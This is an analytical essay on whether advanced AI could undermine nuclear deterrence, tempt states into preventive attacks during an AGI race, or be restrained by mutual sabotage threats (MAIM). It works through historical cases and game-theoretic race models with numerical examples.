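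There are too few cases to estimate how often the fear of decapitation leads to a first strike. Suppose governments have seriously feared decapitation in five independent crises, each with the same chance of a first strike. If that chance was 1 per cent, all five crises would pass without a strike 95 per cent of the time. If it was 10 per cent, they would still do so 59 per cent of the time. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely should, after five crises without a strike, give the lower one a probability of only about 62 per cent. Even if the chance was 45 per cent per crisis, all five would pass without a strike about one time in 20.

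The cases also test only part of the theory. The threshold model predicts a first strike when a government thinks an attack on it is very likely, and the evidence does not show that any of these governments believed this. Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving Soviet ambassador in Washington, thought that only the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had truly threatened a military clash between the superpowers. If he and Miles are right, Able Archer provides little evidence about how frightened leaders behave, because Soviet leaders were not very frightened. The episode is more encouraging if the 1990 review is right, because Soviet leaders then feared a surprise attack and still did not fire.

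## Whether AI could remove the ability to retaliate

None of the governments in these cases had a weapon it could trust to prevent retaliation. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a writer on AI, claims that superintelligent AI could provide one by using sensors to find a rival's nuclear weapons and billions of tiny drones to disable them. If he is right, a state with a large lead in AI could threaten its rivals with nuclear attack without fearing retaliation.

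In a 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, described three ways AI could remove a state's ability to retaliate. An attacker could use AI to destroy every weapon before launch, disable the NC3 system that orders retaliation, or build missile defences that stop whatever survives. They expect deterrence to withstand all three unless AI progresses very fast.

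### How the routes combine

An attacker would probably combine the three routes. Suppose a state has 600 warheads ready to fire. An attack leaves a tenth of them intact, and sabotage of the command system stops the launch order from reaching half of those. Nine-tenths of the warheads that are launched reach the attacker's territory, where defences stop four-fifths of them. About five get through. If decoys defeat the defences, 27 get through, and if the sabotage also fails, 54 do. The attacker would have to be confident beforehand that both the defences and the sabotage would work.

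AI is well suited to searching images for mobile launchers, but it would not help a bomb reach a command post 700 metres underground. Engineers could train AI to distinguish warheads from decoys, but they would need data on the decoys, and a rival could hide its decoys or make them behave misleadingly in tests. Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most plausible way for AI to weaken NC3, even if they only delayed retaliation.

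Many countermeasures are cheap and do not require advanced AI. Lalwani mentions decoy launchers and nets over roads. Winter-Levy suggests driving the launchers faster. Doubling a launcher's speed doubles the stretch of road an attacker has to cover, or quadruples the area if the launcher can leave the road.

Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* follows this contest several steps further. Radar satellites find launchers in the open, so the defender spends weeks or months covering remote roads with tunnels of metal mesh and opaque fabric. The attacker launches satellites that detect engine exhaust leaking through the tunnel walls. The defender then seals the tunnels and filters the exhaust, or switches to electric launchers. By this stage many launchers would probably survive an attack, but they would no longer be a cheap weapon that can hide on ordinary roads.

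### Why a leader might not trust the system

Lalwani asks what a president would do if an AI system reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with certainty. Suppose the system estimates a 99 per cent chance that a strike would prevent retaliation, but the president thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the true figure is only 30 per cent. His estimate should then be about 85 per cent. If the system's estimate rose to 100 per cent, his would rise only to 86 per cent. To be much more confident, he would need evidence that the system was reliable, but nobody can test a disarming strike in advance.

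This distrust is a better safeguard in peacetime than in a crisis. In the earlier example, a government lost 90 if it struck first and suffered retaliation, and 20 if it conceded. With an 85 per cent chance of preventing retaliation, its expected loss from striking falls to 13.5. A leader who compared only expected losses would strike. Most leaders would surely refuse to risk a 15 per cent chance of nuclear retaliation to avoid backing down, but one who already expected war might accept it. Winter-Levy points out that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the late 1940s, when only America had nuclear weapons, partly because its leaders thought the public would not tolerate it.

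The political scientist James Fearon is more confident that deterrence will survive. In his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he uses "AGI" for everything from today's machine learning to systems far better at analysis than humans. He objects that people cannot usefully discuss policy if they may credit AGI with any power that physics allows, so he asks what even a very capable AI could not do. For example, if a general privately tosses a coin to choose between two plans, no AI can know the choice before the order goes out.

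Fearon also doubts that AI could reliably estimate the odds of success for an untried operation with thousands of uncertain steps. If 1,000 steps must all work and each has a 99.9 per cent chance of working, the plan succeeds only 37 per cent of the time. Raising each chance to 99.99 per cent brings this to 90 per cent. A real plan would have backups, so this calculation is too pessimistic, but the planners would still depend on many probabilities they had never measured.

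Edward Geist of RAND goes further, arguing that combining the sensor data to find every weapon may be computationally intractable, meaning that no computer could do it in a reasonable time. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. His caution seems right, because some problems that are intractable in general have good approximate solutions in practice. A disarming strike can tolerate little error, though missile defences would let it tolerate slightly more.

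Even a perfect missile defence would not stop every nuclear weapon. Fearon suggests that states could smuggle small bombs into an enemy's country, much as Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia, or hide weapons on the seabed. But a smuggled bomb is a much worse deterrent than a submarine, because it deters only an enemy who knows or suspects it is there. That enemy will search for the bomb and may treat it as an act of war if they find it.

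Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, are less sure than Fearon. They use OpenAI's definition of AGI, highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. They think nuclear arsenals might resist such systems because the weapons are fairly simple and not networked, but they don't rule out that AI could hack the systems that transmit launch orders.

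### Whether cheap AI research would change the balance

Pimpale replies that a state with much better AI could afford to defeat each countermeasure, given the tenfold fall in hardware costs he expects by the mid-2030s. He measures the effect with the cost-exchange ratio, which is the amount one side must spend to counter each dollar its rival spends on weapons. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender must spend $10 for every dollar its rival spends. If AI reduces the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile still costs $1 million, the defender needs to spend only 10 cents.

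But this example needs a hundredfold fall in price. The tenfold fall that Pimpale forecasts would bring the interceptor down only to $1 million, the same price as the missile. Interceptors also miss. Pimpale gives the existing American ones a 55 per cent chance of success, so it takes six to stop one warhead with 99 per cent confidence, if they succeed or fail independently. Six would cost $6 million after the tenfold fall and $600,000, less than the missile, after the hundredfold fall. But if the missile also carries nine decoys that the defence cannot distinguish from the warhead, the defence needs 60 interceptors, which would cost $6 million even after the hundredfold fall.

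The prices in Pimpale's longer essay are more realistic. In 2011 a ground-based American interceptor cost about $70 million. He thinks an efficient private company could make one for perhaps a quarter of that without AI, and that AI could bring the cost down to about $3 million. But each interceptor sits in a silo costing about $21 million, mostly for materials and manual labour that he does not expect AI to make much cheaper. The cost of an interceptor with its own silo would therefore fall from $91 million to $24 million, less than a fourfold saving. The saving depends heavily on construction costs. If ten interceptors could share a site that cost no more than one silo, each would cost about $5 million, including its share of the site.

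Pimpale also proposes 100,000 interceptors in orbit, for about $20 billion. Half of this is for launching them, at $100 per kilogram. At today's price of about $1,600 per kilogram, launching 100,000 one-tonne interceptors would cost $160 billion. The other half is for building them, assuming $100,000 each. Brilliant Pebbles, a similar American project from the 1980s, had an estimated production cost of about $0.9 million to $1.5 million per interceptor in today's money. At today's launch price and Brilliant Pebbles' production cost, the total would be roughly $250 billion to $310 billion.

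AI may well make the interceptors cheaper to build, but cheaper launches depend mainly on rockets that companies can reuse many times. If such a rocket could lift 100 tonnes, putting the whole system in orbit would take 1,000 launches, or nearly one a day for three years.

Even at $20 billion, the system does badly on Pimpale's own measure. Only interceptors passing near a launch site can reach a missile in time, so he assumes it takes 10,000 in orbit to stop one missile and 100,000 to stop ten fired in quick succession from the same place. Each missile the rival adds to such a salvo therefore requires another 10,000 interceptors, which cost $2 billion at $200,000 each. The rival could probably add a missile for much less. Pimpale recognises the problem with salvos and would add ground-based interceptors to stop whatever got through, but the ground-based interceptors have to deal with the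 decoys.

Testing and manufacturing would limit the project's speed as well as its savings. Suppose a new interceptor takes six years of desk work and four years of building and testing. If an AI did the desk work instantly, development would still take four years instead of ten. Pimpale accepts that experiments limit speed in this way. He regards mass production as the main technical uncertainty, because it depends on practical knowledge that engineers and technicians may never have written down.

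His argument about paperwork is stronger. Weapons makers spend a great deal on documentation and on staff with security clearances. AI could do much of this work, and a government would have to clear an AI system only once. The savings on weapons could therefore be larger than those on similar civilian products, but this falls far short of justifying a tenfold estimate.

A more basic difficulty is that Pimpale's plan works best as a surprise, when mobile launchers are in their garrisons and only a few submarines are at sea, but it needs defences that nobody can hide. A rival that saw tens of thousands of interceptors going into orbit would have good reason to disperse its launchers and send out more submarines. Pimpale suggests that the leading state could instead display its advantage and force its rival to give in without a war, but that would give the rival even more time to prepare.

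Pimpale also thinks that more accurate missiles could make an attack easier for leaders to contemplate. A 1986 study estimated that half-megaton explosions at American silos would kill 2 million to 15 million people through fallout. Pimpale calculates that a missile accurate to 10 to 15 metres could destroy a silo with a 0.3-kiloton warhead, and he estimates that a whole attack with such weapons would kill tens of thousands. Fewer deaths would weaken one important reason for restraint, but would not reduce the danger from a submarine that the attacker had missed.

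### Whether one state could get far enough ahead

Winter-Levy compares how fast a state can turn progress in AI into a military advantage with how fast its rival can adapt. The rival is most vulnerable when the state gains that advantage before the rival has adapted.

In 2026 Pimpale estimated that the United States led China in AI by about seven months, and thought this lead could easily reverse. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of task that models can complete, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. According to Pimpale, leading models in 2026 could complete one-hour tasks with 80 per cent reliability, and this length has been growing exponentially. If it doubled every four months, models would reach tasks of three working days in about a year and a half, well before the early 2030s, when he expects them to handle such work independently.

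His forecast would then be cautious for software and other desk work. AI has also made new discoveries in mathematics and physics, but these are much weaker evidence of how fast anyone could build interceptors, because a mathematical proof does not need a test range or a factory.

If task length doubles every four months, a seven-month lead lets the leader's AI handle tasks about three times as long as its rival's can. This advantage is useful but probably not decisive. If AI began to improve itself and the doubling time fell to one month, the same lead would let the leader's AI handle tasks 128 times as long. This is why very fast progress is an exception to Winter-Levy and Lalwani's argument. Even then, they expect testing, military bureaucracy and leaders' caution to slow the use of any new capability.

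Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient lead would need another two to five years before it could carry out a disarming strike. If China reached the same level of AI seven months after the United States, it would still have 17 to 53 months to respond. It could also start building decoys and covering roads much earlier, with the technology it already has.

The lead could grow. Pimpale suspects that AI companies have similar capabilities partly because researchers move between them and take secrets along. Governments might stop this. Better AI may also help its owner develop the next generation faster. But he thinks slower progress would favour China, which has more industrial capacity to make chips and power data centres.

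A sudden improvement in intelligence analysis is the most worrying case, because the attacker might not need to build anything that its rival could see. Winter-Levy suggests that the United States might quickly become much better at interpreting images and signals it already collects. China might not learn that its launchers had become easier to find, and would then have no particular reason to move or hide them. But better analysis would expose launchers much more than submarines, because sensors collect far less data on submarines.

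*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay that predicts very rapid AI progress, similarly concludes that even a large American lead in AI would probably not overcome China's deterrent, because China has its own AI industry and could use the time its weapons gave it to improve them. Russia has a much larger arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI. The essay considers smaller nuclear powers the most vulnerable.

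On this evidence, AI seems unlikely to give the United States or China a reliable disarming strike against the other by the mid-2030s, unless progress becomes much faster. North Korea is in greater danger, even without a wide US lead over China, because its force is small and it has no ballistic missile submarines hidden in the open ocean.

Even if deterrence survives, AI could change the balance of power. Goldstein and Salib expect a state with AGI to win more proxy wars, because a nuclear arsenal protects a country's own territory much better than its distant interests. If the United States lost the AGI race, it might be unable to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, but it could still deter an invasion of its own territory. Fearon adds that a much larger economy gives a state little power to coerce a nuclear rival over the rival's vital interests. The United States and South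 Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output, according to Winter-Levy, but have had little success in changing its behaviour.

### Acting before the capability exists

New silos and submarines take years to build, so a government worried about losing its deterrent by 2035 has to start building before anyone knows whether the fear is justified. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* develops a theory of how beliefs about technological progress, as well as the progress itself, affect the risks states will take when adding AI to nuclear systems.

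Pimpale expects frightened states to expand their arsenals, shorten their decision times, rely more on launch on warning and compete to control space. Winter-Levy adds that they might delegate launch authority or send their forces fewer radio messages. Each step could help preserve the ability to retaliate, but most would also make an accidental war more likely, even if Fearon were right that no disarming strike is possible.

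There are early signs of such fear. Chinese military researchers have written that AI might cut America's nuclear decision time to 90 seconds, though they were reacting to a forecast, since nobody has shown that the United States can do this. It is harder to show that fear of AI has changed the size of any country's arsenal. China was building its large silo fields by 2021, and better American sensors and missile defences had already given it reason to do so.

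Goldstein and Salib describe a more extreme response, a system that launches automatically unless it receives a coded signal at regular intervals telling it not to. With a daily signal, an attacker might have most of a day to destroy the weapons before they fired. An hourly signal would leave much less time but create 24 times as many chances for an error. If each signal had a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the risk of a mistaken launch over 50 years would be about 2 per cent with daily signals and 35 per cent with hourly ones.

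Decoys, covered roads and backup communications are much safer responses, because they make retaliation harder to prevent without requiring anyone to decide faster. Lalwani wants governments to search their nuclear systems for weaknesses that advanced AI could exploit, and to be careful about presenting AI as a wonder weapon that they must build first. A rival that believed such talk might put its missiles on higher alert years before the weapon existed.

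## Whether a race to advanced AI tempts rivals to attack early

A government that expects a rival's AI to threaten its deterrent in ten years can start building decoys and submarines now. It could also launch a preventive attack while it is still strong enough to win.

War is costly, so both governments should do better with a deal that reflects the coming shift in power. The political scientist James Fearon explained why they may not reach one in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and Robert Powell developed the argument in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). The rising state can offer generous terms today, but it cannot bind itself to keep them once it is strong enough to demand more. The declining state knows this and may prefer to fight now.

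### When a declining state attacks

Suppose a declining state and a rising state dispute a prize worth 1 to each, and the winner of a war would take all of it. The declining state would win a war today with probability p₁ and a later war with probability p₂. War costs the declining state c₁ and the rising state c₂, both measured as shares of the prize. Attacking now is therefore worth p₁ − c₁ to the declining state.

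If it waits, the most it can hope for is a settlement that leaves the rising state just willing not to fight. The rising state would expect 1 − p₂ − c₂ from a later war, so it would concede at most p₂ + c₂. The declining state attacks if

p₁ − c₁ > p₂ + c₂, or p₁ − p₂ > c₁ + c₂

In other words, it attacks when the expected fall in its chance of winning exceeds both sides' combined war costs.

If a state's chance of winning a war will fall from 0.5 to 0.1, and war would inflict losses on each side equal to 0.15 of the prize, the state attacks now because the fall of 0.4 exceeds the combined losses of 0.3. Attacking is worth 0.35 of the prize to it, and waiting is worth at most 0.25. The rising state would gladly offer it 0.4 today, since keeping 0.6 is much better than the 0.35 it would expect from an immediate war. But after the shift, the rising state could expect 0.75 from fighting, so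 it would no longer settle for 0.6.

A state's chance of winning can fall by at most 100 percentage points, so no shift in power makes an attack worthwhile if the combined damage from war would exceed the value of the whole prize. Nuclear retaliation would do more damage than almost anything two states dispute is worth. If the damage to the attacker were five times the value of the prize, the state in the example would attack only if it thought the chance of retaliation was below 2 per cent.

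The speed of the shift also matters. If the same fall took ten years, at 0.04 a year, the declining state would always lose less by waiting another year than by going to war, so it would keep making concessions and never fight. Sarah Kreps argues in Kreps and colleagues' collection that a fast, transparent race to AGI might be safer than a slow one, because a long period of uncertainty about everyone's capabilities makes miscalculation more likely. She may be right about miscalculation, but the commitment problem is worst when power shifts suddenly.

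### What a government would have to believe about AI

The threat of nuclear retaliation restrains a state less when its own survival is at stake. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider the fear that the United States might "trample" other countries by using a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival. A government that expected to be trampled might risk nuclear war to prevent it.

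Decisive AI would also remove the rising state's reason to compromise later. The declining state can extract concessions only because a later war would hurt the rising state, which would have little to fear if it could prevent retaliation. Suppose the declining state expects its chance of survival to fall from 0.9 to 0.1. War now would do it damage worth 0.6, while a later war would do the rising state damage worth only 0.05. Attacking is then worth 0.3 (0.9 minus 0.6) and waiting 0.15 (0.1 plus 0.05 in concessions), so the declining state attacks despite the enormous damage.

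But that government is certain about the future. Patell and Guest point out that a real one might doubt that AI could give anyone such an advantage, that the United States was on course to get it, and that the United States would want to use it to trample rivals. If the government gives each of these three things an even chance, its chance of being trampled is one in eight. Waiting is then worth about 0.81, because its position most likely stays at 0.9. On these figures, it would need to be about 80 per cent sure of being trampled before an attack made sense. It might also expect to catch up eventually, which would make waiting more attractive.

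Fearon, writing about AGI thirty years after his paper on war, thinks the fear that a state with AGI could overpower a nuclear-armed rival is mostly mistaken. He compares a conflict between states without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He thinks a conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state that cares more can outbid a stronger one. Secure nuclear weapons therefore protect against preventive war by making an attack more dangerous for the attacker and by limiting how far a state's position can decline if it waits. Fearon concludes that the prospect of a rival reaching AGI first does not justify an early attack.

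But governments may not share his view. In the same collection, Karl Mueller of RAND stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whether or not they are right. They may also misjudge who controls it. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google-owned DeepMind. The analysts treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. The Chinese government could therefore see a private laboratory's breakthrough as a military threat even if the Pentagon had nothing to do with it.

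### Preventing a monopoly or preserving one

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) present a framework of variables that affect the pressure for preventive war and apply it to three scenarios. They judge that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. They define AGI as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. Their later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion but refers to "preventive attacks" instead of preventive war. The change is useful because a state might bomb one data centre without wanting a war.

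A state that already has AGI is the more likely attacker, even though a state without it has more to fear. The condition for preventive war suggests a reason. A state trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast. If it sees a one-in-four chance that its rival's AI will reduce its own chance of winning by 0.4, the expected fall is only 0.1. A state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do, so it may be nearly certain of losing 0.4 when its rival catches up. Its AI may also let it attack with fewer losses. But if nuclear deterrence survives AI, as seems likely between the United States and China, the state with the monopoly would still face retaliation.

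The newsletter Import AI says this research poses a dilemma for policy experts. If they convince leaders that AI will transform the balance of power, the leaders may prepare better, but they may also see a reason to attack. Keeping quiet seems worse, because leaders would learn of AI's importance anyway, probably late and all at once, and would then be reacting to the kind of sudden shift that makes preventive war tempting.

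### American debates about the Soviet and Chinese bombs

The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union's first test in August 1949, and some officials wanted to preserve it by force. In 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy the nuclear programme of any country it did not fully trust. In 1950 the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb facilities in a week if given the order.

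NSC-68, the Truman administration's main statement of strategy in 1950, considered preventive war and rejected it. It argued that an atomic attack would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender, that the Soviet army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia, and that many Americans would find such an attack repugnant. In 1953 President Eisenhower privately wondered whether the country's duty to future generations might require it to start a war at the best moment. By early 1955 his official policy had ruled out preventive war.

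China's nuclear programme prompted a similar debate. In July 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy Averell Harriman sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about joint action to stop the programme, but Khrushchev was not interested. The following April Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the political cost of an attack, which could only delay the programme anyway. President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked American strike in September 1964, and China tested its first bomb a month later. American analysts had expected the bomb to use plutonium, but it used uranium, so an attack on the reactor they suspected of making the plutonium would not have prevented the test.

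The decision about China fits the condition well, because the United States had tens of thousands of warheads and so expected only a small fall in its relative power. The Soviet case is harder to explain by the expected harm of war alone, because the expected shift in power was large and the Soviet Union could do little damage to the American mainland in 1950. Moral and political objections probably mattered too. If so, the condition identifies when a government has a motive to attack, but many governments with that motive will still not attack.

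Governments have attacked nuclear programmes in other countries. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. None of the three countries attacked had nuclear weapons. RAND (2006) noted how much official interest in pre-emptive and preventive attack grew after the terrorist attacks of September 2001. The invasion of Iraq followed in 2003, and its main justification was a weapons programme that turned out not to exist.

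These cases are only partly reassuring about AI. The United States and China already have nuclear weapons, so each has much more reason for caution than Israel had in 1981. But a government would find it harder to judge when a rival's AI had become dangerous than to recognise a nuclear test, and bombing a data centre achieves little if the model's developer has copied it elsewhere. These difficulties make an attack less attractive, but they also make one based on a mistake more likely.

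### Whether the leader can reassure its rival

Mueller sets out three ways to avert an attack on an AGI project: protecting it so that an attack would fail, threatening to retaliate, and making the status quo more attractive to the rival. Patell and Guest examine how reassurance could do the last of these. They want the United States, for its own sake, to show that it would not trample its rivals even if it could, because a war would do the country great harm even if it won.

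The commitment problem makes reassurance difficult. A president could publicly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, knowing that breaking the promise would damage America's reputation. But an aggressive government could make the same promise, wait until its AI was decisive, and then decide that dominance was worth more than its reputation. Even a sincere president will be replaced, and overwhelming power may change what people want. Patell and Guest think that if decisive power were certain to arrive, credible restraint would require both large policy efforts and technical breakthroughs. They are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which the rival is unsure what AI can do and what the United States intends. In the earlier example, reassurance only has to keep the rival's estimate of its chance of being trampled below 80 per cent.

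### A model in which shared danger can restrain the race

A government that decides not to attack can still race. Two recent models give opposite results on whether both sides would slow down if racing made an AI catastrophe more likely for everyone.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between baseline development and acceleration, which means taking fewer precautions. The country that reaches AGI first gets A and the other gets B. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. A baseline country facing an accelerating rival has a smaller chance, x. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

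With A at 100, B at 20 and x at 0.2, a country can expect the following:

| | Rival stays at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at baseline | 60 | 36 − c |
| Accelerate | 84 − c | 60 − c |

Accelerating while the rival does not is worth an extra 24 before subtracting the danger. In general, mutual restraint is stable if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c

If c is 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma: each accelerates whatever the other does, and both end up with 50 instead of 60. If c is 40, a country that expects its rival to stay at baseline does the same, because accelerating would reduce its payoff from 60 to 44. If it expects its rival to accelerate, it also accelerates, because it gets 20 instead of −4. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are therefore both stable, and the countries need some way of settling on restraint.

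Abraham and colleagues also study a race over many rounds, in which AGI might arrive in any round. If a country breaks an agreement to show restraint, its rival accelerates in every later round. Suppose c is 10, which is too low for restraint to hold in a one-round race. Each round without AGI earns a country 3 if both are restrained, 2 if both accelerate, and 4 if it alone accelerates. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, keeping the agreement is worth 87 and breaking it about 72. If the chance is 50 per cent, keeping it is worth 63 and breaking it 65. An agreement that holds while AGI seems distant could therefore collapse as AGI approaches. The agreement also works only if each country can detect cheating.

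### A model in which shared danger makes no difference

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models the moment when a country decides whether to deploy AGI before its rival does. The AI works safely with probability π, in which case the leader gains a prize, V. Otherwise both countries suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them D. Deployment costs I. If the follower gets none of the prize, the payoffs are:

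- leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- follower: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe term appears in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares them. Leading is better whenever πV exceeds I, however large D is.

Suppose π is 0.5, V is 100, I is 10 and D is 200. The leader expects to lose 60 and the follower 100, so each country rushes to deploy something it expects to be harmful. Doubling D raises the losses to 160 and 200, but the difference is still 40. With D at 200, a country deciding on its own would deploy only for a prize above 220, while in the race any prize above 20 is enough. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region". It grows as the catastrophe gets worse, because a larger D raises the first threshold but not the second.

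He contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. A state that refrains from a nuclear first strike avoids the war, at least for the moment, so the prospect of a worse war makes it more cautious. In his AI race, a country that waits suffers the catastrophe anyway because its rival deploys.

### Whether waiting lowers the danger

Tan says the two models differ because Abraham and colleagues describe countries choosing before a race begins, whereas in his model it is already under way. What matters more is what each country expects its rival to do. In the table above, suppose a country sees a probability q that its rival will stay at baseline. Its own restraint removes the danger only in that case, so it should hold back if

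q × c > (0.5 − x)(A − B)

When q is 1, this is the same as Abraham and colleagues' condition for restraint. When q is 0, the danger has no effect on the decision, as in Tan's model. If c is 40, a country needs to be 60 per cent confident that its rival will show restraint before it does so itself, but if c is 240, it needs to be only 10 per cent confident. A greater shared danger therefore encourages restraint, provided that each side sees some chance that the other will stop.

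Restraint can also help against a rival that keeps accelerating. Abraham and colleagues assume that one accelerating country creates as much danger as two, but acknowledge that two might create more. If the danger lowered a country's payoff by 40 when one accelerates and by 70 when both do, staying at baseline against an accelerating rival would yield −4, compared with −10 for accelerating too.

Tan's result depends on a similar assumption, that the rival's AI is exactly as safe as the leader's would have been. But he also assumes that safety improves with research time, so if the rival needs another year before it can deploy, waiting should make the outcome safer. Suppose the extra year raises π from 0.5 to 0.65. With D at 200, deploying now still looks slightly better, at −60 against −70. With D at 400, waiting is better, at −140 against −160. The size of the catastrophe matters again because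 waiting has reduced its probability.

The effect reverses if each country thinks its rival is more careless. If π would be only 0.35 in the rival's hands, the advantage of deploying first rises from 40 to 70 when D is 200, and to 100 when D is 400. Tan calls this addition a "saviour premium". It may be the most worrying part of his analysis, because it gives the people who most fear a catastrophe the strongest reason to hurry, and each side can easily believe it is the more careful one.

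Tan supports his model by noting that the United States and China sped up AI development while experts were warning of disaster. But both countries would also do this if they were in the prisoner's dilemma that Abraham and colleagues describe, or if their leaders did not believe the warnings. Tan also predicts that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. That seems too pessimistic, since a disaster that frightened both governments could make each more confident that the other would slow down.

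Monitoring could have the same effect. Tan expects that a leader could take its time if it had reliable evidence that its rival was years from deployment. Near the end of the race, however, a lagging country could learn from the same monitoring that it was about to lose, and deploy an unsafe system in response. He would therefore combine monitoring with a promise to share the prize. In the example with D at 200, the follower would need about 48 per cent of the prize to delay deployment until deploying benefited the two countries together. The future winner would have to promise to give away nearly half of its gains, which raises the commitment problem again.

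Secure nuclear weapons might have some of the same effect without a promise. A state that loses the race but can still retaliate keeps its territory and much of its independence, whereas Tan assumes that the winner would dominate the loser completely. If what the loser keeps were worth 30 per cent of the prize, the advantage of deploying first would fall from 40 to 10. A government that believes its deterrent will survive therefore has less reason to race or to attack.

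Neither model includes an attack as an option. In Tan's original example, a country loses 100 if it waits and 60 if it deploys first, so it would prefer to attack if that would reliably stop its rival and lead to a loss of less than 60. It could have this motive without wanting to dominate anyone, because it would be trying to prevent a catastrophe. The loss from nuclear retaliation would normally be far greater than 60 on any sensible scale, unless the government thought the AI catastrophe would be worse than a nuclear war. The country would therefore have good reason to look for something less destructive than war, such as sabotage.

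## Whether threats of sabotage could restrain an AI race

Sabotage appeals to a worried government because it might stop a rival's AI project without starting a war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes the best-known plan for using it, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now chief AI officer at Meta, one of the companies in the race.

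### What would trigger sabotage, and how far it could go

Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state with sole control of such an AI might use it to invent weapons that neutralized its rivals' nuclear deterrents. If the state lost control of the AI, everyone would be in danger. Rivals therefore have a motive to stop the project whether or not they expect the state to keep control.

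The clearest trigger for sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. The paper gives the example of 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year.

The response would start small and could become more severe:

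- spying on the developer's staff, messages and buildings;
- covert sabotage, such as stealing the model, spoiling a training run or making chips fail more often;
- open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants;
- physical attacks on the same targets;
- attacks on many data centres at once, or threats against things unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues want the threat of sabotage to provide most of the restraint. They propose that governments discuss possible acts of sabotage in advance, so that none mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. Governments would build data centres far from cities, keep AI chips away from reckless regimes, and use inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services. They would also improve their cyberweapons so that they never had to resort to bombing, and agree not to fortify their data centres.

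In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney complain that it is unclear whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. It is partly both. Hendrycks and colleagues think that large AI projects are already easy to sabotage, and they predict that states will exploit this whatever anyone advises. They recommend ways to keep the resulting standoff stable.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

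The name imitates mutual assured destruction, but the two arrangements have less in common than it suggests.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What the threat would destroy | Cities, armed forces, the government | An AI project |
| When a state carries it out | After an attack, or while missiles are in flight | Before the rival has a decisive AI |
| What a state must observe | Missiles or nuclear explosions | Research progress inside laboratories |
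| What must stay vulnerable | Both sides' cities | Both sides' AI projects |
| What must survive the rival's efforts | Some nuclear weapons and a way to order their use | Some way to sabotage the project |

The most important difference is timing. A state with missile submarines can wait weeks to confirm that it has suffered a nuclear attack. A state that relies on MAIM has to act on a forecast, because by the time it has proof of its rival's dominance it may be too late. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept this in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, and say that MAIM is a form of pre-emption that critics should not judge by the standards of retaliation. Much of it would be preventive rather than pre-emptive, since the rival may be months or years from being able to attack anyone.

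The two threats also deter differently. Nuclear retaliation punishes an attacker, while sabotage mainly denies a state what it is racing for. The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, see this as a weakness of sabotage. They argue that a state that gives up its project loses essentially the same thing as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well keep going.

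A small model shows how much this matters. Suppose a successful project is worth G, costs K, and has a chance s of being stopped by sabotage. If the state also suffers an extra penalty L when that happens, racing beats giving up when

(1 − s) × G > K + s × L

With G at 100, K at 10 and no extra penalty, the state races unless sabotage is at least 90 per cent likely to succeed. A penalty of 50 lowers that threshold to 60 per cent. To deter the state, sabotage therefore has to be very reliable, or the saboteur has to threaten something beyond the project. Such a threat is near the top of the escalation ladder.

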